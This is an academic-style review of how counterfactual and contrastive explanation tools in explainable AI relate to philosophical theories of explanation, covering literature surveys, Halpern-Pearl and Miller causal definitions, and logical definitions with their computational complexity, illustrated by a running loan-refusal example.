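On 2 October 2020, Stepin and colleagues searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases that cover all scientific fields. They looked in titles, abstracts and keywords for "counterfactual" or "contrastive" within three words of "explanation" or a related word. They then ran two narrower searches. The search for theories also required a word such as "definition", "theory", "inference" or "implication". The search for tools also required a word such as "generate", "framework" or "model", and covered only computer science, mathematics and engineering.

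These two searches returned 338 records. The reviewers removed 136 duplicates, then rejected 75 records based on their titles, abstracts and keywords and another 33 after closer reading. They added 19 papers from the reference lists of the remaining papers, for a total of 113. Of these, 74 define contrastive or counterfactual explanation or discuss theories of it, and 52 present a tool. Both counts include the 13 papers that do both.

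A search like this can miss a tool whose abstract mentions only "recourse" or "foils", although checking reference lists probably recovered some of these. The search also covers an early stage of the field, since 50 of the 52 tools appeared between 2017 and 2020. Most of the tools (42) explain classifiers like the one Ana's lender uses.

### What the thirteen papers have in common

Stepin and colleagues report the 13 papers as 11.5% of all 113 publications in the review. But 61 of those publications, such as philosophical articles on causation, present no tool. The share of tools that build on a theory should be calculated out of the 52 tools.

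| Group | Number | Share of all 113 publications | Share of the 52 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool papers that also count as theory | 13 | 11.5% | 25% |
| Tool papers that turn a theory into their own definition | 3 | 2.7% | 5.8% |

A quarter is much higher than 11.5%, but the standard for counting as theory was low. A paper qualified if it clearly defined contrastive or counterfactual explanation and referred to other publications in the field, even if those were about software. Ten of the 13 qualified with definitions that suited their own task or followed common usage in AI. For example, Ghazimatin and colleagues explain a recommendation by finding past actions of the user without which the system would have recommended something else. Poyiadzi and colleagues define a counterfactual as "the new state of the object". These definitions may serve their purpose well, but they aren't evidence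 that the papers drew on philosophy.

DiCE is one of the ten. The other four tools described earlier are among the 52 but not the 13. By this count, DiCE is closer to theory than Merrick and Taly's method, although only their method gave Lipton's answer to Ana's question about Ben.

Such counts can't establish how faithful tools are to a theory, because they record only what researchers wrote about their tools. A tool can meet a philosopher's conditions without its makers having read the philosopher, or fail them despite many citations. To measure fidelity, reviewers would have to choose a theory, ask each tool questions with definite foils, and check the answers against the theory's conditions. The count does show that few toolmakers presented their work as an application of a theory, which makes it less likely that the tools meet a theory's conditions.

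The count may also be too low. Stepin and colleagues mention two tools that draw on theory but are not among the 13. Lucic and colleagues based a method for explaining large forecasting errors partly on Lipton's work, and Kusner and colleagues used Pearl's causal models to study whether a classifier's decisions are fair. Adding these two to the original three gives 5 of 52, or just under 10%.

The reviewers warn that the number of papers in both groups may be misleading, because toolmakers often redefine explanation without referring to theorists. They suggest that Lewis's idea of the closest possible world is implicit in almost all the tools. But the tools measure distance differently from Lewis, so this implicit use of his idea is not enough to give them a theoretical basis.

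### What three toolmakers did with a theory

Kean's system, the oldest in the review, follows Lipton in taking a contrastive explanation to be the difference between the causal explanation of the fact and that of the contrast. The system answers questions by reasoning over a knowledge base, a store of explicitly stated information, and Kean did not design it to explain machine learning. Without it, only two of the 52 tools, or about 4%, build on a theory.

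The clearest case of a tool built on a theory is an old one, perhaps because it uses a knowledge base, which can state causes explicitly. A program can then look for a cause that bears on the fact and not on the foil. A trained classifier has no such list of causes. Stepin and colleagues observe that some rule-based systems have a theoretical justification, while newer tasks pose problems that the theories don't yet address. They therefore want toolmakers to read the theories and theorists to update them.

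The second tool, by Aguilar-Palacios and colleagues, forecasts the sales of retail promotions, and their paper refers to Lipton's definition of contrastive explanation. The tool contrasts each forecast with similar promotions, so it answers a congruent question, "why P here but Q there?" Lipton's condition suits this kind of question best, but the tool selects the similar promotions by a weighted distance, whereas Ana chose Ben herself.

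Bertossi draws on Pearl and Woodward. He defines a causal counterfactual explanation as the set of original feature values that a minimal intervention would change. For Ana, the explanation would be "your income is 40" instead of "you would have needed 50". This is an improvement because it cites a fact about her actual application. But "your debt is 20" fits the definition equally well, so the definition wouldn't help with her question about Ben.

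So even these three tools adopt only part of what a theory requires. Theorists and toolmakers also differ in what they are trying to describe. Two thirds of the theoretical papers (49 of 74) concern causal explanation, whereas most of the tools change features without establishing causal relations between them. Stepin and colleagues think this partly explains why so few tools appear to be based on theory.

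Their review also shows that people would rarely have noticed if a tool failed to meet a theory's conditions. In 17 of the 52 cases, the paper reports no evaluation of the tool. Most of the others rely on automatic measures, such as how far the changed input is from the original, how many features differ, or how long the explanation is. None of these measures tests whether the explanation gives a difference between the fact and the foil. Only two papers combine automatic measures with human judgements.

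### Missing causal foundations

Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, examined whether explanation methods are based on a formal theory of causation. They focused on model-agnostic methods, which can explain any classifier because they don't depend on its inner workings, and concluded that these methods are not based on one. The only exception they found was a recourse method from Karimi's group, which follows Pearl in treating a person's actions as interventions in a causal model.

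Chou and colleagues searched three databases, including the two that Stepin and colleagues used, and sorted the results with a program that groups papers by the words they contain. They then selected 240 records by hand, without following up reference lists. Some of their totals are inconsistent: they mention 26 algorithms in one section and 18 in another, and their count of Scopus results rises from 116 to 709 after they remove duplicates. Percentages calculated from these figures would be unreliable, but the main finding doesn't depend on them, because the review describes the algorithms one by one.

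They also classify the algorithms by underlying theory, but most of their categories are computing techniques. For example, one group uses genetic algorithms, which repeatedly combine and alter candidate answers and keep the best. Another group uses Shapley values. A tool can belong to such a group without following any account of what an explanation is.

The main exception is the group of tools that search for the nearest changed input. Chou and colleagues trace this idea to Lewis, who they think defined a counterfactual by its minimum distance from the original case. But unlike these tools, Lewis didn't use closeness to choose the supposition, so the link to him is weaker than the classification suggests.

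Chou and colleagues go further and claim that the major algorithms provide spurious correlations instead of causes and effects. This seems too strong for explanations of the classifier, because anyone with access to the classifier can check them by running it again. The claim seems fairer for predictions about Ana's life.

Their conclusion also has little bearing on contrast. A tool could include a complete causal model of income and debt and still use the wrong foil. It could also compare Ana's file with Ben's without any model of what caused either person's income or debt. So a causal foundation would help with some of the philosophers' requirements but not others.

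### An early check of references

In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) tried a simpler approach and looked at what researchers cited. They took 23 articles from the reading list of a workshop on explainable AI, excluded one, and judged 17 of the remaining 22 to be on topic. A paper scored 1 if it cited suitable research on how people explain things, and 2 if it also described an algorithm based on that research. Their table gives four of the on-topic papers a score of 1 and one a score of 2, but the text mentions only four papers in total that cited such research, including the one that built on it.

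Miller and colleagues were checking for social science, so their survey could easily have missed a philosophical foundation. They counted cited research only if it supported its claims with data from experiments on human behaviour. Lipton argues from examples, so a tool that implemented his difference condition perfectly and cited nobody else would have scored 0. LIME scored 0, although its makers had run a series of experiments on how people evaluate explanations. Miller and colleagues recognised these limits and called their survey "merely illustrative".

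Later researchers have not always reported the results accurately. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) states that none of the 23 papers included any empirical testing, but the original table lists four of the on-topic papers as having an evaluation based on human behaviour.

### Counting tests with users

Suh and colleagues repeated the check on a much larger scale. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, of which 253 used terms that suggested tests with people. They read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the full set, had evaluated an explanation method with people.

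That figure is best read as a minimum, because the 253 include only papers that used a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The search terms don't include "study", so an abstract that mentioned only a "user study" would not have qualified. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that the search is imprecise, but note that even ten times as many tests would raise the share to only 7%.

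They did not repeat the part of the 2017 check that is more relevant here, which was whether the papers build on research about explanation. They left that for later work and noted that the old criterion might be out of date. They found that 11 of the 253 papers cited the 2017 article, and that five of those 11 had no evaluation with people, even though the article calls for such evaluations. This is another reason not to treat a citation as evidence of influence.

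The usual figure for counterfactual explanations alone is higher. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) cites a 2021 survey by Keane and colleagues, which found that researchers had tested only 21% of 100 methods with users. The survey isn't quite consistent, since it also gives a count of 25 papers with such tests. It found only seven papers that compared one method with another in a user study. Most of the rest compared an explanation with no explanation, which can show that explanations help but not which method gives better ones.

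Keane and colleagues also noticed that automatic evaluations often assume what they are supposed to show. For example, a researcher who believes that good explanations stay close to the original input builds a program that minimises distance, then reports the short distances as evidence of quality. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) tested this kind of assumption by comparing standard measures with people's ratings on three datasets. The correlations were generally weak and varied greatly between datasets.

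More user tests would be welcome, but they wouldn't show whether the tools meet a theory's conditions. Ana might give the advice to earn 45 a good rating and later find out that earning that much only gets her a review.

### Definitions in recent papers

The reviews from 2021 are now old for such a fast-moving field. Even then, Keane and colleagues found 48 methods that two reviews from the previous year had not covered. The newer counts cover explainability as a whole and don't repeat Stepin's comparison of tools with theories, so they give only indirect evidence of whether tools now build on theories more often.

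In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) analysed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve. About 20% emphasised theory, but the theoretical parts usually dealt with side issues. User studies appeared in 11%.

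To check the language model, Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 of the questions themselves and agreed with it on 22 (88%). An error rate of about 12% is as large as the share of papers with definitions, so the true share could be quite different from 11%. But it would take much larger errors to close the gap between 11% and the 77% of papers with new methods, so the finding that new methods far outnumber definitions is fairly safe.

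It is less clear that this applies to counterfactual tools. The most common topics in the sample were concept-based explanations, which describe a model in terms of ideas that people recognise, and studies of models' internal workings. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite counterfactual explanations as a good example because they have a precise objective, finding the smallest change to the input that alters the prediction. Their examples include the methods of Wachter and Mothilal.

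That objective is precise enough for researchers to check whether a program achieves it. But "alters the prediction" leaves out the foil, and "smallest" depends on a measure of distance that no philosopher of explanation has proposed. A program could ignore Ana's foil and still meet the definition. It would also do well in a review that counts formal definitions, however much it differed from Lipton's or Woodward's theory.

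Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend that researchers turn to philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to decide what counts as an explanation. Miller and colleagues made much the same recommendation nine years earlier, which suggests that the field has been slow to follow it.

User demand may be part of the reason. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Asked how they had chosen a method, 52.9% cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 47.1% cited popularity, and only 29.4% cited rigorous research behind it. The sample is small, and "rigorous research" need not mean philosophy. Still, users could easily choose a tool that was simpler to install over one that met Lipton's condition.

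## Definitions that put the philosophical conditions into causal models

Lipton's difference condition is too loose to program because it leaves open what counts as a cause, which event "corresponds" to it, and what to do when the foil never happened. Miller's *Contrastive explanation* (2021) answers these questions with mathematical conditions that a computer could check in principle. The conditions build on the definitions of cause and explanation in Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2005).

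### What counts as a cause

In this framework, a context gives values to the variables that the causal model leaves unexplained, and the equations determine the rest. In the lender's model, the context sets Ana's income at 40 and her debt at 20. The equations then give a score of 20 and a refusal.

Let M be the model, u the context, φ the event whose causes we want, and X = x a statement that certain variables have certain values. X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

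1. X = x and φ are both true in the context u.
2. φ would have been false if the variables in X had taken some other values x′ while some set of variables W kept their actual values w. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ. The arrows stand for interventions, ¬ means "not", and ⊨ means that the formula is true of the model in that context.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

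Halpern published this simplified version in 2015, and Miller adopts it. Ana's income of 40 is an actual cause of her refusal, because the lender would have approved her if her income had been 50. Her debt of 20 and her score of 20 are actual causes too. Her income and debt together are not an actual cause, because each meets the first two conditions on its own.

The set W can be empty, as it is for Ana, but it matters when there is a backup cause. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, imagines an employer who hires a candidate only if neither Billy nor Cindy objects. Billy rejects religious people and Cindy rejects non-religious people. If a religious candidate had not been religious, Cindy would have rejected them, so a search that varied only religion would find no effect. But if we hold fixed that Cindy didn't object and make the candidate non-religious, the employer hires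 them, so the candidate's religion is an actual cause of the rejection.

### What the asker already knows

Halpern and Pearl distinguish explaining an event from listing its causes, because an explanation should tell the asker something new. They borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of working in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows only about his job or only about the dangers of asbestos needs to hear about the other.

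They represent what the asker knows as a set K, which contains every context she considers possible. X = x explains φ relative to K if it meets four conditions:

1. φ is true in every context in K, so the asker accepts that it happened.
2. In every context in K where X = x is true, X = x meets the first two conditions for an actual cause of φ.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets condition 2.
4. X = x is true in some contexts in K and false in others, so the asker doesn't already know whether it is true.

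Suppose a forest burns down only if lightning strikes or two arsonists both drop matches. The asker doesn't know whether there was lightning, or whether either arsonist acted alone. Naming both arsonists explains the fire, but naming only one doesn't, because his match made no difference in some of the contexts she considers possible.

This is a demanding standard, so Halpern and Pearl also allow partial explanations. Suppose Victoria has a tan, and the asker knows that she might have got it in the Canary Islands or at a tanning salon. "She went to the Canaries" isn't a full explanation, because the weather there may have been bad. If the asker gives sunny weather a probability of 0.9, the trip is a partial explanation with a "goodness" of 0.9.

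Some events have no explanation under this definition. If Ana knows the lender's formula and everything in her file, K contains a single context, so nothing can meet condition 4. That seems right, since she already knows why the lender refused her.

### Miller's pairs

Miller replaces the single event φ with a fact φ and a foil ψ, and the single cause with a pair ⟨X = x, X = y⟩. Both halves concern the same variables, with the values x belonging to the fact and the values y to the foil. For an alternative question, "why φ rather than ψ?", the pair is a contrastive cause if it meets five conditions:

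1. X = x is all or part of an actual cause of φ.
2. ψ is false.
3. We can intervene on some variables to reach a hypothetical situation in which X = y is all or part of an actual cause of ψ. In symbols, this situation is (M with W ← w, u).
4. Every variable in X has different values in the two halves, so xᵢ ≠ yᵢ for each one.
5. We can't add another variable to X without breaking one of the other conditions.

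Condition 4 is Miller's version of the difference condition, and it can make answers much shorter. Miller's earlier draft, *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), illustrates this with two diagrams of the same network, one for the fact and one for the contrast case. A full explanation would have to cover 25 causes in both, while a contrastive one needs only the few that differ.

A congruent question, "why φ here but ψ there?", has two real contexts, u and u′. The pair must then meet four conditions:

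1. X = x is all or part of an actual cause of φ in u.
2. X = y is all or part of an actual cause of ψ in u′.
3. Every variable in X has different values in the two halves.
4. We can't add another variable to X without breaking one of the other conditions.

Answering a congruent question doesn't require imagining a hypothetical situation, which fits Lipton's admission that his condition works best with two actual cases. When the article appeared, Miller knew of no work in explainable AI on congruent questions, although there is evidence that people ask them. In a 2019 study of an AI system for intensive care, some clinicians wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but different diagnoses.

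### Bees, flies and plans

Miller illustrates the definitions with imaginary software that sorts pictures of small animals by comparing their features to a table. In the table, a bee has six legs, five eyes (including compound eyes), four wings and a stinger. A fly has the same legs and eyes but two wings and no stinger. The software labels anything that doesn't match the table "unknown".

Two contrastive causes explain why the software labelled a picture a bee rather than a fly. The insect has four wings rather than two, and a stinger rather than none. Having six legs is also a cause of the label "bee", since with five legs the label would have been "unknown". But flies have six legs too, so this cause fails the difference condition. Comparing a picture of a bee with a picture of a fly gives the same two contrastive causes.

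Someone who can see only the wings can also answer the question well. They couldn't fully explain why the label is "bee", but they could say that the animal has four wings rather than two. Miller uses this to support Lipton against philosophers who think that explaining "P rather than Q" just means explaining P and explaining not-Q.

The other example is a planning program, which chooses actions to reach a goal. Two actions would achieve the same goal, but each has its own precondition. In one run only the first action's precondition holds, so the program chooses that action. In another run only the second action's precondition holds, and it chooses the second. The contrastive explanation cites the two preconditions, with their values reversed between the runs, and leaves out the goal because it didn't change. (Another of the planning examples contains a slip. Its equations would select both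 actions, although the text says that the program selects only one.)

The congruent definition also extends to outcomes from two different models. For example, Ana might have sent the same application last year and got the loan because the lender used a different formula then. The answer would be a pair of equations, the old rule and the new one, and would include none of Ana's features. None of the five tools described earlier can return such an answer.

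### Checking Ana's refusal

Take the question why the lender refused Ana rather than approving her, and the proposed answer that her income is 40 rather than 50.

| Condition | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause of the fact | With an income of 50 she would not have been refused, so her income of 40 is a cause of the refusal | Met |
| 2. Foil is false | The lender did not approve her | Met |
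| 3. Cause of the foil | If we set her income to 50, the lender approves her, and it would not have done so at 40 | Met |
| 4. Difference | 40 and 50 are different | Met |
| 5. Nothing to add | Income is a complete cause by itself, so income and debt together are not part of any actual cause | Met |

A debt of 20 rather than 10 also passes, and so does a score of 20 rather than 30. The answer about the score is closest to the actual reason for the refusal. A search over changed inputs could not return it because the score isn't an input. It is available here only because the causal model has a variable for the score.

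The definition has no measure of distance, so an income of 40 rather than 500 also satisfies it. It can't express "below 30" directly either, because each half of a pair gives exact values. Halpern and Pearl face a similar problem with either-or explanations, which they exclude. They solve it by adding a variable to the model, such as one that records whether there was any arsonist. The lender's model could likewise have a variable for whether the score is below 30.

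More seriously, the five conditions accept some absurd answers. Suppose someone tells Ana that the lender refused her because her income is 40 rather than 30. Her income of 40 is a cause of the refusal, as before. For condition 3, we can intervene on both features so that she earns 30 and owes nothing. Her score would then be 30, and the lender would approve her. Her income of 30 would be a cause of the approval, since the lender would have refused her with an income of 20. The other conditions hold too, so the definition accepts an answer that suggests she earns too much.

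Condition 3 causes this fault by allowing other variables to change, but the bee example depends on that freedom. A bee with two wings still has a stinger, so the software would label it "unknown". We have to change both features to get a fly. Miller proves that applying a complete and consistent set of pairs together produces the foil, but this doesn't help someone who receives a single pair. A stricter definition could require the foil's values to produce the foil with everything else in the file unchanged. The bee answer would then have to cite the wings and the stinger together, which condition 1 currently rules out.

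### Checking Ana against Ben

For Ana's question about Ben, the two contexts are their actual files.

| Condition | Income: hers 40, his 55 | Debt: hers 20, his 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause of her refusal | Met: with 50 she would have got the loan | Met: with 10 she would have got the loan |
| 2. Cause of his approval | Met: with 45 he would have gone to review | Met: with 30 he would have gone to review |
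| 3. Difference | Met | Not met |
| 4. Nothing to add | Met | Irrelevant, since condition 3 fails |

The definition therefore gives Lipton's answer. The pair of scores, 20 and 35, also satisfies it. Applying the definition doesn't require choosing a distance or imagining a changed applicant.

The definition works less well when Ana is compared with Carla, who earns 65 and owes 30. Income again counts as a contrastive cause, but so does debt. Ana's debt of 20 is a cause of her refusal, and Carla's debt of 30 is a cause of her approval, because with a debt of 40 Carla would have gone to review. The two values differ, so "you owe 20 and she owes 30" qualifies, although giving Ana Carla's debt would lower Ana's score to 10. Merrick and Taly's method handles this case better because it gives the two differences opposite signs. A program could also test each difference separately by copying Carla's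 value into Ana's file and checking whether the decision changes.

### When the asker knows the file but not the rule

Miller defines a contrastive explanation by taking a contrastive cause and adding conditions about the asker's knowledge, modelled on Halpern and Pearl's. The asker must accept that the fact happened and the foil didn't. The pair offered as an explanation must be a contrastive cause in every context she considers possible where X = x is true, although here it need not come from a minimal cause. The pair must contain nothing unnecessary, and she must be uncertain about both parts of it.

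Ana knows her income and debt, so the pair "40 rather than 50" fails, even though it might be useful to her. She doesn't know the formula. For such cases, Miller, like Halpern and Pearl, has a more general definition in which K contains possible models as well as possible contexts, and the answer can include a statement about the model. In one example, someone knows the value of every variable in a program that checks picture labels, but not the rule for passing a picture, so the explanation is that rule. By analogy, the lender should tell Ana that it approves an application only if income exceeds debt by at least 30.

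This is close to what Buijsman, and White and Garcez, want from an explanation, and they reached it without considering what the asker knows. The general definition needs a small rewording, though, because it still requires uncertainty about the value of some variable, so an answer that consists only of a rule doesn't strictly qualify.

The requirement is also too strict for the question about Ben. "You earn 40 and he earns 55" would tell Ana something new, because she doesn't know his income, but she is already certain of her own. Miller applies the requirement less rigidly in practice. In an example about a spider with seven legs, the explanation mentions that a normal spider has eight because this makes the contrast clear, although the asker could have worked it out.

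### Repairs to the definition of explanation

Halpern later revised the definition of explanation that Miller relies on. McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, compare the original definition with Halpern's revision and one by the philosopher Borner. They show that the original's defects carry over to contrastive explanations, where they can get worse.

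One defect of the original definition is that it sometimes gives no explanation when there is an obvious one. Suppose that either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start a forest fire, and that the asker initially considers every combination possible, including neither. The original definition gives no explanation because it requires the fire to be certain. The revised definition accepts lightning and the match as explanations.

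The other defect is irrelevant detail. Now suppose lightning is still enough to start a fire, but a match starts one only if someone has spilled benzine. The asker knows lightning struck. She doesn't know whether anyone dropped a match, but she knows that if they did, benzine had been spilled. The table shows what each definition accepts. In the last column, "no match" is short for "no match rather than a match", and likewise for the others.

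| Definition of explanation | Why is there a fire? | Why is there a fire rather than no fire? |
|---|---|---|
| Original, as Miller uses it | Lightning with a match; with no match; with benzine; with no benzine | A match; no match; benzine; no benzine |
| Halpern's revision | Lightning; a match | Lightning; a match |
| Borner's | Lightning; a match with benzine | Lightning; a match; benzine |

The fire itself also counts as a trivial explanation under the last two definitions. Under the original definition, lightning alone is not an explanation because the asker already knows about it. Adding "and no match" gives the asker new information, but that information isn't relevant. The contrastive version omits the lightning and treats the absence of a match as a reason why there is a fire rather than none. McAreavey and Liu call this "seemingly nonsensical".

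Halpern's revision no longer requires the asker to be certain of the fact. Instead, setting X to x must bring about the fact in every context she considers possible, and some part of X = x must belong to an actual cause of the fact whenever X = x and the fact are both true. An answer she already knows now counts as a trivial explanation instead of being ruled out.

Borner objects that the revision can leave people with riddles. In the table, it accepts "a match" without the benzine because the asker could deduce the benzine from what she knows, but people often fail to make such deductions. In Borner's definition, a complete answer must guarantee the fact in every context, and the speaker may leave out only what the asker is already certain of.

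The three definitions also disagree about Ana. Suppose a clerk sees only her score of 20 and knows that her file shows either an income of 40 and a debt of 20, or an income of 30 and a debt of 10. Under the original definition, "her income is 40" explains the refusal. The revised definition rejects this answer because an income of 40 with a debt of 10 would have led to approval. It accepts "her debt is 20", which ensures refusal at either income and lets the clerk infer that her income is 40. Borner's definition requires both numbers, which seems the most helpful answer for a busy clerk.

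The revision still allows irrelevant detail in some cases. In a story about two people throwing things at a bottle, both "Billy threw and Suzy was sober" and "Billy threw and Suzy was not sober" count as explanations of why the bottle broke, although neither counts under Borner's definition.

### One form for all three versions

McAreavey and Liu build a contrastive version of Halpern's revision and another of Borner's definition. They then prove that these two and Miller's version all fit one pattern, a slight generalisation of an alternative definition that Miller had already given. A pair ⟨X = x, X = y⟩ is a contrastive explanation if it meets four conditions:

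1. X = x is all or part of an explanation of the fact.
2. After some intervention, X = y is all or part of an explanation of the foil.
3. Every variable in X has different values in the two halves.
4. We can't add anything to the pair without breaking one of the other conditions.

Conditions 1 and 2 leave ordinary explanation undefined, and any definition of it can be used. The proofs assume that the asker never considers it possible for the fact and the foil to both be true, which Miller's own proof assumed without stating. This assumption automatically holds for refusal and approval, since they exclude each other.

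This result partly supports the philosophers who build contrastive explanations out of ordinary ones. Lipton's point still holds, because the answer needs only the parts of the two explanations that differ. But a bad account of ordinary explanation will make the contrastive account bad too, regardless of the difference condition. McAreavey and Liu call this dependence both a strength and a weakness. Condition 2 of their pattern also still allows interventions on other variables, which produced the absurd answer about Ana's income. They cover only alternative questions, so they offer no repaired definition for Ana's question about Ben.

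### From definitions to programs

To apply these definitions, a program needs a causal model, a foil and some representation of what the asker knows. Several of the five tools described earlier accept a foil, but none of the five represents the asker's knowledge or uses a causal model of the world.

Miller, Beckers, and McAreavey and Liu provide definitions and small worked examples, but no software for real models. Existing programs meet some of the requirements. Karimi's recourse method uses a causal model but looks for the easiest action rather than the difference between fact and foil. According to Miller, a 2020 method by Madumal and colleagues does use that difference. It explains reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. Kean's older system also looks for the difference but has no model of the person asking.

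Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi's probabilistic contrastive counterfactuals (2021) instead use what Pearl calls the probability of sufficiency, which is roughly the chance that setting some features to given values would bring about an outcome if nobody interferes with anything else. A probability is useful when people differ in ways the model can't predict. If debt tends to follow income, an income of 60 would get Ana approved, but it might not be enough for someone who borrows more freely.

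Beckers argues that this kind of sufficiency can mislead people who want to act on it. In one example, adapted from Karimi's, a lender requires income plus five times savings to exceed 225,000. An applicant who earns 50,000 and starts with a deposit of 25,000 builds up savings of 40,000 and gets the loan. If the lender says only that this income and deposit are enough, the applicant may conclude that the savings don't matter, spend 20,000 of them, and be refused.

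The remedy is to list the variables that should be left alone. A counterfactual explanation in Beckers's sense contrasts two values, as Miller's pairs do, and also specifies which variables to hold fixed and which to leave alone. For example, one such explanation might be that the lender refused an applicant because they earn 75,000 rather than 85,000, with their deposit held fixed at 2,500 and their savings left to change with income. This would be a clear improvement on the usual "if you had earned 85,000", and a programmer could add such a list to an existing tool if the causal model were available.

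Beckers says that complete causal models are "notoriously hard to come by", but assumes perfect knowledge of one. This assumption is reasonable for working out concepts, though a lender can't make it. Methods that combine a partial causal model with a trained classifier look more practical, and Beckers considers them promising.

### Whether a model of the classifier is enough

Miller responds to the shortage of causal models by arguing that the classifier can serve as one. A spider's eight legs help to cause the classifier's output, even though its genes are what make it a spider. A simple mapping from features to outputs is enough for the definitions. McAreavey and Liu likewise say that structural equations can easily capture the changed inputs that explanation tools return.

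The reply works for questions about the files, as it did for the tools' counterfactuals. For example, the checks against Ben used only the lender's formula.

The reply doesn't work when an explanation is used as advice. Beckers gives the example of a bank where everyone with a safety deposit box gets a loan, because only people with large savings rent one. A classifier might learn to approve anyone with a box. "You have no box" could then be a true explanation of a rejection, but renting a box wouldn't make anyone better able to repay a loan.

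Beckers also proves that when a model treats the features as independent, so that none affects another, several notions of sufficiency become equivalent, and so do several notions of counterfactual dependence. The program then no longer has to distinguish between holding debt fixed and leaving it alone. This is convenient for questions about the file, but for questions about Ana's life, that distinction determines whether she needs an income of 50 or 60.

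A model of the classifier can also be too coarse. The best answer to Ana's question was her score, which the lender's formula calculates explicitly. A neural network may have millions of internal variables and none that a customer would recognise. Researchers could label some internal pattern "ability to repay", but Halpern and Pearl point out that naming an unknown factor can create an explanation where there was none. In their example, a television has no picture and nobody knows why. Adding a variable for the unknown cause is enough to make that cause count as an explanation. They compare this with using gods to explain the inexplicable. Anyone who adds a variable for "ability to repay" should therefore show that changing it changes the decision in the way the model predicts.

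Another difficulty is the number of sets that could serve as W. With 100 features there are about 10³⁰, too many for a program to try them all.

A program with access to the classifier still needs the foil and information about what the asker already knows. The program can prompt the asker for the foil. A lender could make a rough assumption about the asker's knowledge, for instance that applicants know their own files but not the formula or anyone else's file. Under the general definition, Ana would then be entitled to the relevant part of the formula, which lenders may want to keep secret. A full answer about Ben would also reveal his income.

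## Logical definitions and proofs: what can be combined and what it costs

Miller's definitions need a causal model, which a lender may not have. Some logicians avoid this problem by defining explanations using only entailment. One statement entails another if the second is true in every possible case where the first is true. Anyone who can write a classifier as a formula can check entailment without knowing the causes. Such definitions are also exact enough to prove which properties an explanation can have and how long a program may need to find one.

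### Two reasons and a shared part

Geibinger and colleagues start from Van Bouwel and Weber's distinction between comparing two objects and comparing two properties of one object. Their answer to a question about two objects has three parts: a statement θ about the first object, a statement θ′ about the second, and a statement χ that is true of both. Let P be the property that only the first object has, and Q the one that only the second has. The parts must meet three conditions:

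1. θ and χ together entail that an object has P and not Q, while θ′ and χ together entail that it has Q and not P.
2. The three parts are as short as possible in total.
3. Among the shortest answers, χ is as long as possible.

For Ana and Ben, P is refusal and Q is approval. If the available statements give exact amounts, the answer is "earns 40" for Ana, "earns 55" for Ben, and "owes 20" for both. Lipton's condition would exclude the debt, but here it is included as something the two applicants share, because an income of 40 guarantees refusal only if we also know the debt.

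The third condition matters for Carla, who earns 65 and owes 30. If only exact amounts are available, the answer is that Ana earns 40 and owes 20, while Carla earns 65 and owes 30. This lists Carla's larger debt among the reasons for her approval, although it counted against her. If the vocabulary also includes "owes at least 20" and "owes at most 30", which are true of both women, these statements can go into χ, leaving only the incomes in θ and θ′. Both answers contain four basic statements, so the third condition selects the second one. The definition therefore gives a good answer for Carla only if someone has supplied a suitable vocabulary.

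Geibinger and colleagues offer two definitions for questions about a single object. One compares the shortest reasons for the two outcomes, and the other uses the smallest change to the object. In their example, a classifier labels any bird with a beak pouch a pelican. It labels a small bird without a pouch a seagull if the bird has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet.

Even in a purely logical setting, the shortest reason for a classification can differ from the smallest change that would produce it. Suppose a large bird has a pouch, a white body, webbed feet and no grey wing. The smallest change that would make it a seagull is to remove the pouch and shrink the bird. But the shortest reason for being a seagull is having no pouch, being small and having a grey wing. The first definition therefore mentions a grey wing, which this bird wouldn't need to become a seagull.

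All of this is hard to compute. Computer scientists usually call a problem feasible if a program can solve it in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. For problems in the class NP, a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. Geibinger and colleagues prove that their two-object problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems one level above NP. Even checking an answer to it can be slow, because the program has to confirm that the entailment holds for every possible input. Simplified versions of the two single-object problems are just as hard.

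They still managed to solve small cases with answer set programming, in which the programmer states what a solution must satisfy and a solver searches for one. They trained decision trees on three standard datasets, about irises, wine and glass, and used the trees' own thresholds as the basic statements. There were between four and seven of these per tree. The solver explained why one iris was a versicolor rather than a virginica: its petals were between 2.45 and 4.75 cm long and at most 1.65 cm wide, and wider petals would have made it a virginica. (The paper's commentary says longer petals, but by its own formulas this flower would have stayed a versicolor.)

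The solver covers both single-object definitions and a comparison of whole classes. It doesn't cover the two-object definition needed to answer Ana's question about Ben.

### How "why" and "why not" are related

Most logical work on classifiers uses simpler definitions. A "why" explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the decision, whatever the other features are. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) defines a "why not" explanation as a minimal set of feature values that can change the decision if they change while the others stay fixed. In one example, a model predicts "reads" for something short and would predict "skips" if it were long, so its length is a "why not" explanation.

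Geibinger and colleagues credit Ignatiev, Narodytska, Asher and Marques-Silva with showing that "why" and "why not" explanations are duals. Each explanation of one kind is a minimal set that contains at least one value from every explanation of the other kind. Ana's refusal has two "why not" explanations, her income and her debt, because changing either could change the decision. The only minimal set that contains a value from each is her income and debt together. This is also the only "why" explanation, because neither value guarantees refusal by itself.

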